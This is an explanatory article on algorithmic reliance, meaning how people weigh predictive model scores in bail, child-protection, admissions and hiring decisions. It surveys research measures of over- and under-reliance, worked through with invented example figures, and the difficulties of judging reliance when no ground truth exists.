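# Algorithmic reliance: when a model's score weighs too much in a human decision

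## Decisions made by a person who sees a model's score

Algorithmic reliance is the weight a person gives to a computer model's output when making a decision. It arises when an organisation shows a judge or recruiter a statistical prediction but leaves the decision to them. The prediction is meant to carry some weight. It is hard to say how much is too much, especially when nobody can establish afterwards what the right decision would have been.

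A predictive model is a rule that software derives from records of past cases. It gives each new individual a probability of some outcome. The person deciding usually sees a coarser number or category, the shown score, instead of the raw probability. The shown score may be a risk band or a decile, where 10 means the tenth of the pool with the highest probabilities and 1 means the tenth with the lowest. The person also has information that the model lacks, and makes the decision.

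*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) studied the 2021–22 admissions cycle at a highly selective US university, where officers read each application alongside a decile for the applicant's predicted chance of admission. At bail hearings, judges in many US courts see the Public Safety Assessment, which estimates how likely a person released before trial is to miss court, be arrested again, or be arrested again for a violent crime (Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, *About the Public Safety Assessment*). Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Employers such as Microsoft and PayPal use software from Eightfold that scores a candidate's fit for a job from zero to five. Job seekers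 are suing over the data behind it and Eightfold rejects their claims, but *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool used by Microsoft* (Kulp, 2026) reports that nobody disputes the score itself.

### Where the score comes from

The training data are past cases, each pairing what was on file at the time with what happened next, and the model summarizes the patterns that link the two. For the Allegheny tool, the developers used nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014 and 800 items of administrative data, such as earlier referrals. Developers also choose which outcome the model predicts, and that choice changes who scores high. The current version of the Allegheny tool predicts only whether a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again, but the developers dropped that outcome because including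 it meant a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

The bail tool is simple enough to calculate by hand. Its developers analysed about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions and chose nine factors, each worth a fixed number of points. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) shows how the points convert to scores. Someone with a prior conviction (1 point) and one missed hearing in the past two years (2 points), but no other relevant factors, has 3 points for risk of failure to appear, which convert to a score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 6.

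In the admissions case, the model was trained on the university's files from the two previous cycles to predict whether the university would admit an applicant. In *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests*, Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims (2023) tested an earlier model of this kind on 13,248 applications and found that it did better than a rule of thumb based on SAT scores.

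A decile score of 8 means that the applicant's predicted chance of admission is higher than that of about 70 per cent of the pool. It is easy to misread as an 80 per cent chance, but the university admitted 5.44 per cent of applicants, and most people with an 8 were refused.

### Accuracy, calibration and ground truth

A model's accuracy is how well its predictions match what happened, checked on cases that weren't used to build it. A common measure for models that rank people is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. It is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen person who had the outcome above a randomly chosen person who didn't. Guessing scores 50 per cent. Like any measure of accuracy, the AUROC describes the group as a whole, so a high value doesn't guarantee that the model is right about a particular person.

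Calibration is a separate property. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 30 of every 100 people it gives a 30 per cent chance turn out to have the outcome. A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless to the admissions officer if it gives every applicant the pool's overall rate of 5.44 per cent, because identical scores don't show which applicants are stronger.

Ground truth is an independently established right answer against which someone can check a prediction or a decision. For example, a biopsy can provide the ground truth for a radiologist's reading of a scan. Developers always test a model against some recorded outcome, but that outcome may not be the ground truth for the decision the model informs. The two match closely when the question is whether a released defendant will come back to court, because court records show who did. They match less closely in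 child protection. The Allegheny model predicts removal by a judge, whereas Allegheny County's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm. A child can come to harm without a judge ever hearing of it. In admissions, the recorded outcome is what officers decided in earlier years, so a model's high accuracy means that it agrees with those officers and is no evidence that they chose well.

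### What is left to the person

Organisations differ a good deal in how tightly they tie the score to the decision. The bail tool recommends neither release nor detention. Judges typically also have the facts of the case, the strength of the evidence and the person's ties to the community, and they may hear argument from both sides. A validation study of the tool in Fulton County found only a loose link between the score and the decision to detain. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research reports that nearly 40 per cent of the people the county detained had a 1 or 2 on the six-point scale for missing court, and about 10 per cent of those it released had a 5 or 6. The score therefore doesn't settle the decision, but these percentages don't show how much it influenced any given judge, because a judge who never looked at it would also detain some low-scoring people because of the charge.

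Allegheny County ties the score more closely to the decision. When the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" alert instead of a number, and the software selects an investigation by default. When the score is 1 to 12 and the household has no child under seven, the default is no investigation. Supervisors can override either default, and the county says they regularly do. The investigators who take over a case never see the score.

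Until 2025, two people scored each Virginia Tech applicant's short essays. Now one person and one AI model score them, and another person reads the essay if the scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale (Virginia Tech, 2025). Fortune (2025) reports that the university trained the model on past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric. The university describes the model's job as confirming the human score, and admissions staff make all the final decisions.

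### How people respond to a score

Research on decisions made by people who see a model's score often uses four terms from psychology. Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) explains that this can mean favouring the system's output even when other information contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount or avoid an algorithm's advice, often after seeing it err. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that people may then ignore accurate recommendations. Algorithm appreciation is the tendency to give advice more weight when it seems to come from an algorithm than from a person. Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to shift towards a number seen earlier, even if that number carries no information.

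Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* that automation bias occurs in experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. The EU's AI Act now uses the term. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to stay aware of a possible tendency to over-rely on the output.

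To judge that a decision shows automation bias, one has to know what the unbiased outcome would have been, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Anchoring is easier to detect because an experimenter doesn't need to know the correct estimate. The experimenter can show some people a high number and others a low one, and see whether the two groups' estimates differ.

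### One applicant, two scores

Suppose a selective college could have used either of two models to score its applicants, and the two are equally accurate over the whole pool. From the same file, Model A gives one applicant 8 out of 10 and Model B gives 5. The reviewer sees only one of the scores.

Two models can make the same number of mistakes but make them about different people, so they can disagree about a person without either having malfunctioned. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. In the college admissions experiment, Lee and colleagues had two models of similar accuracy score every applicant, and 2,213 of the 19,545 applicants (about one in nine) had scores exactly three deciles apart.

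There are two things to ask about the reviewer's use of the score:

- Does using the score make decisions more accurate?
- Would this decision have differed if the reviewer had seen the other score?

Testing whether a score makes reviewers more accurate means comparing how often they are right with and without it, over many cases where the ground truth is known. To test whether a different score would have changed a decision, we can compare the decisions reviewers make about the same applicant after seeing an 8 and after seeing a 5, even if we don't know which decision is correct.

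Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the other. Suppose admissions did have a ground truth, so that each of 100 applicants either would or would not complete the degree, and a correct decision admits those who would and refuses those who wouldn't. A reviewer who admits everyone with a score of 7 or more gets 80 of the 100 right, whichever model supplies the scores. Suppose also that both models lead to the right decision for 70 applicants and the wrong one for 10. For the remaining 20, the models lead to opposite decisions, and each is right about 10 of them. The applicant who received an 8 from one model and a 5 from the other is one of these 20.

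Here are four reviewers who might have the file. The figures are invented.

| What the reviewer does with the score | Right without a score, per 100 | Right with a score from either model, per 100 | Decision after seeing 8 | Decision after seeing 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits at 7 or more | 70 | 80 | Admit | Refuse |
| Admits at 7 or more, but was a better judge to begin with | 80 | 80 | Admit | Refuse |
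| Reads every file with a 5 or more a second time, then decides on the file | 70 | 75 | Admit | Admit |
| Ignores it | 70 | 70 | Refuse | Refuse |

The reviewer in the top row gets ten more decisions right in every hundred whichever model the college bought, but the outcomes for 20 of the applicants depend on that choice. The better judge who adopts the same rule gains no accuracy, and the same 20 outcomes now depend on the choice of model. Reading the higher-scoring files twice improves accuracy somewhat. This applicant gets in with either score, since an 8 and a 5 both earn a second reading, though someone with a 5 from one model and a 4 from the other might fare differently. The reviewer who ignores the score gets no benefit from it, and swapping the models changes none of that reviewer's decisions.

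The two questions can also have different answers for a single decision. Suppose the applicant would have completed the degree, and the reviewer in the top row admitted them after seeing the 8. That decision was correct, but the same reviewer would have refused the same applicant after seeing Model B's 5.

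## Reliance judged by whether the advice was right

Most researchers who study reliance want to know whether advice makes decisions more accurate, so they choose tasks whose answers they already know. For example, a participant reads a hotel review and says whether it is genuine or fake, then sees a model's prediction and answers again. The experimenter can then mark the first answer, the model's prediction and the final answer as right or wrong.

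Psychologists call this arrangement a judge-advisor system, in which the judge makes the decision and the advisor provides the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured "appropriate reliance" on AI advice. In 20 of them, participants decided both before and after they saw the advice. The experimenters defined appropriate reliance differently, and Raees and Papangelis sorted their definitions into a traditional view (10 studies), an appropriateness view (10) and a dominance view (2).

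### Eight ways a case can go

Three answers that can each be right or wrong make eight combinations. The table labels each combination under the three views. The last column gives figures for an invented participant who judged 100 hotel reviews.

| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance | 10 |
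| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 15 |
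| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance | 40 |

The traditional view judges reliance by the advice and the final decision, ignoring what the person decided before seeing the advice. On this view, people over-rely when they end up with the model's wrong answer, and under-rely when they end up with a wrong answer although the model's was right. A participant who first judged a fake review genuine, and kept that answer when the model agreed, counts as over-relying just as much as one who first judged it fake and then switched to the model's answer.

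Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) introduced the appropriateness view in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* because they thought it mattered what a person would have decided without the advice. If we know only how often people agree with right advice, we can't tell whether they recognised it as good or had reached the same answer on their own. In their example, a physician who would have diagnosed a cancer unaided misses it after seeing incorrect advice. They argue that this is ethically very different from a case where the physician would have missed the cancer anyway.

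Schemmer and colleagues count only the four combinations in which the person's first decision differs from the model's advice. When the first decision, the advice and the final decision are all the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the model or on themselves. When the person first agrees with the model but then chooses something else, the researchers doubt that "reliance" is the right word.

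Cabitza and colleagues, who proposed the dominance view, label all eight combinations and sort them by whether the result was beneficial or detrimental. When the person and the model initially disagree, "over-reliance" means switching to the model's advice, whether or not the advice is right. A participant who drops a wrong answer for the model's right one therefore shows "beneficial over-reliance", which the traditional view calls "appropriate reliance".

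The choice of view also changes the over-reliance rate. In the invented case the model was wrong about 30 of the 100 reviews, and the participant's final answer matched the model's on 15 of them, so the traditional rate is 50 per cent. But the participant had already made ten of those 15 mistakes alone. If those ten cases are left out, the participant gave up a right answer for wrong advice in 5 of 20 cases, or 25 per cent. A third formula, in an appendix to the review by Raees and Papangelis, divides those five cases by all 50 disagreements and gives 10 per cent. All three rates describe the same behaviour, so an over-reliance rate means little unless the researchers also state what they divided by.

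### Taking right advice and resisting wrong advice

Schemmer and colleagues measure appropriateness with two ratios. For relative AI reliance, they take the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, and work out the share in which the person switched. For relative self-reliance, they take the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, and work out the share in which the person held firm. For the invented participant:

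- Relative AI reliance = 18 / (18 + 12) = 0.60
- Relative self-reliance = 15 / (15 + 5) = 0.75

Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and neither is much use alone. Someone who always follows the model scores 1 for relative AI reliance and 0 for relative self-reliance, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. A high score on both requires some ability to tell good advice from bad. The invented participant has some of that ability, having switched in 60 per cent of the disagreements where the model was right but only 25 per cent where it was wrong.

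That ability makes it possible for a person and a model to do better together than either would alone, which researchers call complementary performance. The participant's first decisions were right on 60 reviews (20 where the model disagreed and 40 where it agreed), the model was right on 70, and the participant's final decisions were right on 73.

Researchers who take the dominance view use odds instead of proportions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) gives the formulas. One measure, detrimental algorithmic aversion, divides the odds that the participant keeps a wrong answer despite right advice by the odds that they drop a wrong answer for right advice. The participant did the first in 12 of the 100 cases and the second in 18. Both odds are calculated over all 100 cases, which gives (12/88) / (18/82), or 0.62. A value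 below 1 means the participant accepted the model's correction of a mistake more often than they rejected it.

The other measure is a ratio that shares its name, automation bias, with the psychological tendency. It compares the right answers a participant lost to wrong advice with those they kept despite it, and here it equals (5/95) / (15/85), or 0.30. A value above 1 would mean that the participant lost more right answers than they kept.

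Measuring reliance on right and wrong advice separately can reveal effects that overall accuracy hides. In an experiment with 200 participants, Schemmer and colleagues gave some people an explanation of which features had influenced the model. As Casolin and colleagues summarise the result, those people were better at accepting correct advice (relative AI reliance) than people who saw no explanation, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how well they rejected incorrect advice (relative self-reliance). Casolin and colleagues then tested several styles of explanation on 274 participants and found no evidence that any of them improved reliance. Explanations that included examples of similar cases were associated with more reliance on incorrect advice, even though they seemed to make the model's predictions easier to interpret.

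These findings come from a narrow range of people and tasks. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, mostly crowd workers, and two used people with relevant expertise. In seven studies, the researchers simulated the AI instead of building one. Raees and Papangelis also note that these measures have mostly been tried on classification tasks with a fixed ground truth. The findings therefore describe how lay people use advice on questions that have a correct answer, and it isn't safe to assume that a judge or an admissions officer would score the same.

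### Grading the outcome or the strategy

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, use the term outcome-graded reliance for reliance judged by whether the advice turned out to be right. They object that people can't know whether they relied appropriately until the result is in. A bad result also doesn't show that the decision was a mistake. A patient who chooses the best doctor in the world and has an unlucky outcome still chose well.

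They also object that the outcome-graded definition judges reliance differently in cases that looked the same when the decision was made. Suppose two people with identical files apply for a bank loan, and the model predicts that both are unlikely to default. One repays and the other defaults. By this definition, the loan officer was right to rely on the model for the applicant who repaid and wrong to rely on it for the one who defaulted, although nothing in their files distinguished them.

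Luck of this kind does not average out over a large number of cases. If eight of every ten applicants with that file repay, an officer will be right most often by accepting the model's prediction every time. Two of every ten of those decisions will still count as over-reliance.

Schemmer and colleagues allow for this to some extent. They distinguish random errors, which have no pattern a person could spot, from systematic errors, which do. If all of a model's errors are random, they say, a person does best by always following the model if it is better than they are on average, and never following it if it is worse. They designed their ratios for the harder situation in which many errors are systematic and a careful person can catch them. In practice a model will make both kinds, and the ratios don't separate them.

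Judging reliance by whether the advice was right is fairest when a person can check the advice before acting on it. Fok and Weld use the example of a maze. If the model draws a path through it, anyone can trace the path and see whether it crosses a wall, so a person who accepts a false path has been careless. Nobody can do the same for a prediction that a defendant will be arrested again, because the event hasn't happened yet and depends partly on information that is available to neither the person nor the model.

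Fok and Weld propose an alternative, strategy-graded reliance, under which following the model is appropriate when it can be expected to do better than the person, and rejecting its advice is appropriate otherwise. They imagine someone who has historically been right 60 per cent of the time and has a model that is right 99.999 per cent of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the model, but the model turns out to be wrong, that reliance is inappropriate under outcome grading. Strategy grading would count it as appropriate, which seems right.

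The difficulty is deciding what the expectation should rest on. If it rests on past performance alone, the person always defers to whichever of the two has the better record, and the pair can never beat the better one. It could also draw on the details of the case. Experienced photographers usually leave the camera's exposure on automatic but override it in snow, where they know it errs. Or it could draw on the advice itself, since someone who knows that a model rarely gives false positives can accept its positive answers and check only the negative ones. A decision to follow the model may be appropriate given its overall record but inappropriate given what the person knew about the case. Fok and Weld also concede that people who misjudge their own accuracy relative to the model's may do worse under such a policy.

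Another of their examples is less persuasive. Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories with help from a model that is right only 10 per cent of the time. Both can always tell whether the model is right, and when it is wrong they work out the answer themselves. Alone, Avery is right 80 per cent of the time and Blake 50 per cent. With the model, Avery's expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82 per cent, and Blake's is 55 per cent, yet both have near-perfect outcome-graded reliance. Fok and Weld treat this as a weakness of the definition, but Avery and Blake use the advice equally well, and their accuracy differs because Avery is better at sorting images. The example is a good reason to report accuracy alongside reliance, which Fok and Weld also want, but a weaker reason to give up the measure.

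### How often to follow the model, and when

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, give researchers a way to grade the strategy numerically. They start from a contradiction in earlier experiments. People with a model often do better than people alone but worse than the model alone, which suggests that they follow it too little. Yet when researchers count errors in the usual way, most of the loss seems to come from people accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they follow it too much.

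Guo and colleagues think the usual definition combines two separate problems. A person can follow the model too often or too rarely overall, or follow it about the right number of times but in the wrong cases. To separate these, they treat every decision as a choice between two recommendations, the person's own and the model's. The researcher must also assign a payoff to each possible result. Here a right answer on a hotel review earns one point and a wrong answer earns nothing, but a payoff rule can penalise some mistakes more than others.

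The *reliance level* is the probability that the person chooses the model's recommendation when it differs from their own. Agreements don't count because there is nothing to choose between. The invented participant switched in 23 (18 + 5) of the 50 disagreements, so the reliance level is 0.46. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) calculates the same proportion and calls it the "switch fraction". The reliance level alone doesn't show whether 0.46 is too high or too low.

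Guo and colleagues compare the participant with an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely each recommendation is to be right. They begin with what this decision-maker could earn without looking at individual cases. The best policy would be to pick either the person or the model and use that one's answer every time. The score from this policy is the *rational baseline*. For the 100 reviews it is 70 points, the model's score.

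The ideal decision-maker then looks at each case and follows whichever recommendation has the higher expected payoff. The resulting score is the *rational benchmark*, and it depends on how well the details of each case show which recommendation is right. Suppose that 25 of the 50 disagreements are about very short reviews, and the model is right on all of them. On the other 25, the model is right five times and the person 20 times, and nothing in the reviews shows which five. The ideal decision-maker follows the model on the short reviews and the person on the rest, and gets 25 + 20 = 45 of the disagreements right. Adding the 40 reviews that both got right brings the total to 85 correct.

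This ideal decision-maker follows the model in 25 of 50 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 0.50. A person above that level over-relies, and a person below it under-relies. The participant, at 0.46, under-relies slightly, even though their traditional over-reliance rate was 50 per cent.

The ideal decision-maker still gets five of the disagreements wrong, because nobody could have predicted those five. Grading by outcome would count them against the decision-maker, whose relative AI reliance would be 25/30, or 0.83, instead of 1. The framework of Guo and colleagues does not penalize these errors.

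The participant scored 73, 12 points short of the benchmark. To find out why, Guo and colleagues calculate a *mis-reliant benchmark*, the best score available to someone who follows the model exactly as often as the participant did but picks the best cases in which to do it. The participant followed the model 23 times, so this person would follow it on 23 short reviews and get them all right. They would miss the two remaining short reviews and get 20 of the others right. Adding the 40 agreed cases brings the total to 83.

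| Quantity | Formula | Invented participant |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | R₀ | 70 |
| Rational benchmark | R | 85 |
| Possible gain from combining person and model | Δ = R − R₀ | 15 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | Rᵐ | 83 |
| Observed performance | B | 73 |
| Reliance loss | (R − Rᵐ) / Δ | 2/15 = 0.13 |
| Discrimination loss | (Rᵐ − B) / Δ | 10/15 = 0.67 |

*Reliance loss* is what a person loses by following the model too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss* is what they lose by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both by the possible gain to compare experiments with different payoffs. The participant loses two points by following the model slightly too rarely and ten by following it in the wrong cases. Urging this person to trust the model more would recover at most two points, so teaching them to spot the short reviews would help far more.

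Measuring the loss in points also avoids treating harmless differences in reliance as serious errors. If the person and the model are both guessing, any reliance level from 0 to 1 earns about the same number of points.

### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to data from three earlier experiments. In the first, Lai and Tan asked people to spot deceptive hotel reviews and varied the information they saw from the model. The model was so much better at the task than the participants that the rational benchmark was only slightly above the rational baseline. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' judgments, so the experiment was poorly suited to finding complementary performance.

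Guo and colleagues could still partly explain why some displays worked better than others. People who saw the model's overall accuracy did better than people who saw a heatmap of the words behind its prediction. Reliance loss was similar in the two groups, and the difference came from discrimination loss.

Bansal and colleagues made sure their model was about as accurate as the participants, who answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People using the model did better than either the model or people alone, but adding explanations brought no significant further gain. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people over-rely on the model. In the reanalysis, participants did follow the model more often than was optimal, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss in performance came from misjudging which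 questions to follow it on. If that is right, advice to be more sceptical of the model wouldn't have helped these participants much.

In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the model's prediction together with the defendant's profile, and others made their own prediction before seeing the model's and could then revise it. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo and colleagues found that those who predicted first had lower reliance loss but slightly higher discrimination loss.

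This also matters for relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, because both measures require a first decision. If making that decision changes how people use the advice, the procedure alters the behaviour researchers are trying to measure. The admissions officers in the study by Lee and colleagues saw the decile as they read, so they may behave more like Fogliato's participants who saw everything at once.

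The reanalyses have a weakness in their rational benchmark. Calculating it properly requires knowing how often each recommendation is right in cases of a given kind, but almost every hotel review or defendant's profile is unique. Guo and colleagues mainly used an approximation that treats the recorded outcome of each case as something the ideal decision-maker could have known. This brings back the hindsight that Fok and Weld objected to and probably makes discrimination loss look larger than it is. Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases instead, which is reassuring, though this check depends on how the cases were grouped.

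The framework also assumes that the person picks one recommendation or the other. It doesn't fit someone who first estimates a 40 per cent risk, sees the model's 60 per cent and settles on 50. For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is how far the person moved towards the advice as a share of the gap between their first estimate and the advice.

### Current experiments

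Researchers still use the older measures. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made 50 predictions with advice from several AI systems at once. The researchers counted following the majority of the systems as reliance, and calculated relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance for cases where the participant had first disagreed.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why it helps to separate how often people follow advice from when they follow it. The researchers gave people advice based on more than one kind of data, either fused into a single recommendation or broken down by kind, and added written explanations for some of them. The explanations seemed to help slightly, raising the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with fused advice and 3.8 points with advice broken down by kind.

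The researchers then split the results by whether the AI had been right. When it was wrong, people correctly overrode it 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference well within chance. The researchers also found no evidence that the effect of explanations on people's willingness to follow the advice depended on whether it was right. They warn against concluding that explanations helped anyone tell good advice from bad. If people follow advice more often, and the advice is usually right, their appropriate reliance will go up even if their judgement hasn't improved.

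### What a researcher needs for each definition

A researcher can use these definitions only with certain information in hand:

- **Over-reliance and under-reliance in the traditional sense:** the advice, the final decision and the right answer for each case.
- **Relative AI reliance, relative self-reliance and the dominance ratios:** all of the above, and the decision that the person made before seeing the advice.
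- **Strategy-graded reliance:** the expected accuracy of the person and of the model, given what the person knew at the time. The right answer to the case itself isn't necessary, but the estimates normally come from earlier cases whose answers are known.
- **Reliance loss and discrimination loss:** the person's own recommendation, the model's recommendation and the final decision, with a payoff for every combination of decision and outcome. The researcher must also know, or be able to estimate, how likely each outcome is given what the decision-maker could see.

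## Decisions with no right answer to check against

The measures in the previous section require a right answer, but in bail, sentencing, child protection and admissions, one is often unavailable for several reasons. The reason matters because some of the usual tests still work when the outcome is missing, but not when people disagree about what the decision is for.

### Outcomes seen only for some people

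If a judge detains a defendant, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the outcome, or label, is recorded only for people who received a particular decision. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, hiring, lending, financial auditing and wildlife conservation.

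Suppose a tool marks 30 defendants as high risk. The judge detains 25 and releases five, and police later arrest three of the five. The tool was right about three of the five people whose outcome is known. Across all 30, it could have been right about as few as three people (10 per cent) or as many as 28 (93 per cent), depending on how many of the 25 detained people would have been arrested if released. Statisticians call this partial identification, meaning that the data narrow the answer only to a range.

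The five released people are a poor guide to the other 25, because the judge probably had a reason for releasing them that isn't in the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) narrows a range to a single figure by making two assumptions. Among people with the same recorded data, the decision must be unrelated to what each person would do if released, and every kind of person must have some chance of release. The first assumption is hard to believe when the judge has information that the model lacks. The second fails if judges detain everyone of a certain kind, because there are then no outcomes for similar people who were released. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here even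 when researchers have all the relevant information.

A trial in four Utah counties comes closer than most to meeting the first assumption. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests, randomised by whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment and a recommendation derived from it under a local framework. The judges decided from files alone, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the same files, including the arresting officer's sworn account.

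Even there, the raw figures can be misread. In cases where the judge didn't see the tool's output and the tool would have recommended release without cash bail, 9.8 per cent of the people whom the judge released without cash bail were arrested again within two years, compared with 14.0 per cent of those on whom the judge imposed it. Nobody saw how the second group would have behaved without bail, so the difference doesn't show that the judges had spotted riskier people whom the tool missed.

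Imai and colleagues also point out that the right decision depends on whether a defendant would be arrested with cash bail and whether they would be arrested without it, but we can observe only one of these outcomes. Some defendants would be arrested either way, and some wouldn't be arrested in either case. For others, bail would prevent an arrest or lead to one. So when police arrest someone whom a judge released without cash bail, that doesn't necessarily mean the release was a mistake.

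Accuracy-based tests still work for people whose outcomes are on record. A researcher can calculate an over-reliance rate for released defendants, as long as nobody presents it as the rate for all defendants. Mistaken high scores are harder to detect than mistaken low ones. If a judge accepts a mistaken low score and releases the defendant, a later arrest can expose the error, but detaining someone because of a mistaken high score removes the evidence that the score was wrong.

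### A stand-in for the outcome

In the Utah trial, "new criminal activity" meant an arrest or citation for an offence that could lead to incarceration. This measure misses a burglar whom the police never catch and includes an innocent person whom they arrest. Researchers call such a measure a proxy. A court warrant over a missed hearing is a better proxy, because it closely matches failure to appear.

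Every accuracy-based test can still be run on a proxy, such as arrests in place of crimes, so the problem is easy to overlook. Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods, 30 of every 100 released defendants commit a crime. Police patrol the first more heavily and catch 40 per cent of offenders there, against 20 per cent in the second, so they arrest 12 of every 100 defendants in the first and six in the second. A model trained on arrests will rate the first group as twice as risky, and new arrest data will seem to confirm it. A judge who knows about the patrols and treats the two groups alike will appear to under-rely on the model.

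Collecting more arrest records wouldn't help, because they would be biased in the same way. Comparisons between defendants from the same neighbourhood are safer, since police there catch offenders at the same rate. The tests also remain sound when the proxy is close to what the decision is about, as with missed hearings. Otherwise, they measure how well people use a score to predict arrests, and a researcher needs an independent measure of crime to test how well people predict crime itself.

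### Aims that conflict

Knowing exactly how every applicant would turn out wouldn't settle who should get a university place or a housing voucher. Lee and colleagues describe how admissions officers have to compose a class that satisfies several goals, which often compete, so they don't simply admit the applicants at the top of a list. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) discusses research showing that the priority categories for vouchers mix local ties, health needs and traditional ideas about who deserves help.

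Accuracy-based tests run into problems even when a decision has only two aims. Suppose a judge wants to prevent crime and also to avoid detaining people needlessly. A defendant has a 30 per cent chance of committing a crime if released, and detention would prevent it. If a needless detention counts as a harm of 1, detaining this defendant has an expected harm of 0.7. If a crime is twice as bad as a needless detention, release has an expected harm of 0.3 × 2, or 0.6, and is the better choice. If a crime is three times as bad, release has an expected harm of 0.9, and the judge should detain the defendant.

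Two judges can therefore agree on every fact and still decide differently without either making an error. Guo and colleagues' measures of reliance require a payoff for each result, so they can't determine which judge is right. Following a tool's advice to detain counts as relying on it too much under one judge's payoffs and as using it well under the other's.

Researchers can still test each aim separately, for example by checking whether a score helps officers predict who will graduate. They can also repeat a payoff-based test with a range of weights for the aims. If a reviewer ignores advice that would have served every aim better, that was a mistake whatever the weights. Such cases are easy to judge, but a selective university has many applicants who are stronger on one aim and weaker on another.

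### Models trained on past decisions

When an admissions model learns from officers' past decisions, its accuracy is only how often it agrees with those decisions. If a university then decides to take more students from schools it used to overlook, an officer who follows the new policy will often disagree with the model, which counts as under-reliance by the traditional measure.

People's use of the score can also make the model look more accurate. If officers rely on the score, more of their decisions will match it, and developers who check the model against those decisions will measure higher accuracy even if the decisions are no better.

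Accuracy tests can show whether a model has learned an institution's past practice, which is useful if the institution wants to continue it. To judge whether the practice was good, researchers need a separate outcome. In university admissions, that outcome could be graduation, but the university only sees graduation for students who enrolled, and graduation is only one of the things the university wanted.

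### Comparing judges who receive similar cases

Imai and colleagues mention several remedies for selective labels. One is to use cases assigned to decision-makers more or less at random. Each judge then gets a similar mix of defendants, and a lenient judge will release some people whom a strict judge would have detained.

Suppose the strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and police rearrest six of them, while the lenient judge releases 80 of 100 and police rearrest 12. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, plus 20 more, those 20 account for the six extra arrests, a rate of 30 per cent. Researchers can then compare the tool's predictions for people like these with what happened, even though the strict judge would have detained them all.

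The subtraction works only if the judges agree about whom to release first and differ only in how many people they release. If one judge is lenient about drug offences and another about theft, the extra 20 people aren't a distinct group. The method also can't be used to study defendants whom every judge detains, who may be the ones with the highest scores.

Random assignment can't correct a bad proxy, since the outcome in this example is still arrest. It also can't settle a conflict between aims. If two admissions officers receive similar files and one admits more musicians, the comparison shows that they differ, but the university still has to decide whose choices it prefers.

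### Using an expert panel as the standard

Another option is to ask several experts to decide each case and treat their shared answer as correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest a version of this for selective labels. When experienced decision-makers consistently reach the same conclusion, a developer can use that conclusion to fill in outcomes that nobody observed. For example, if child-protection screeners consistently dismiss a certain kind of report, the developer can treat those reports as low risk even though nobody investigated them.

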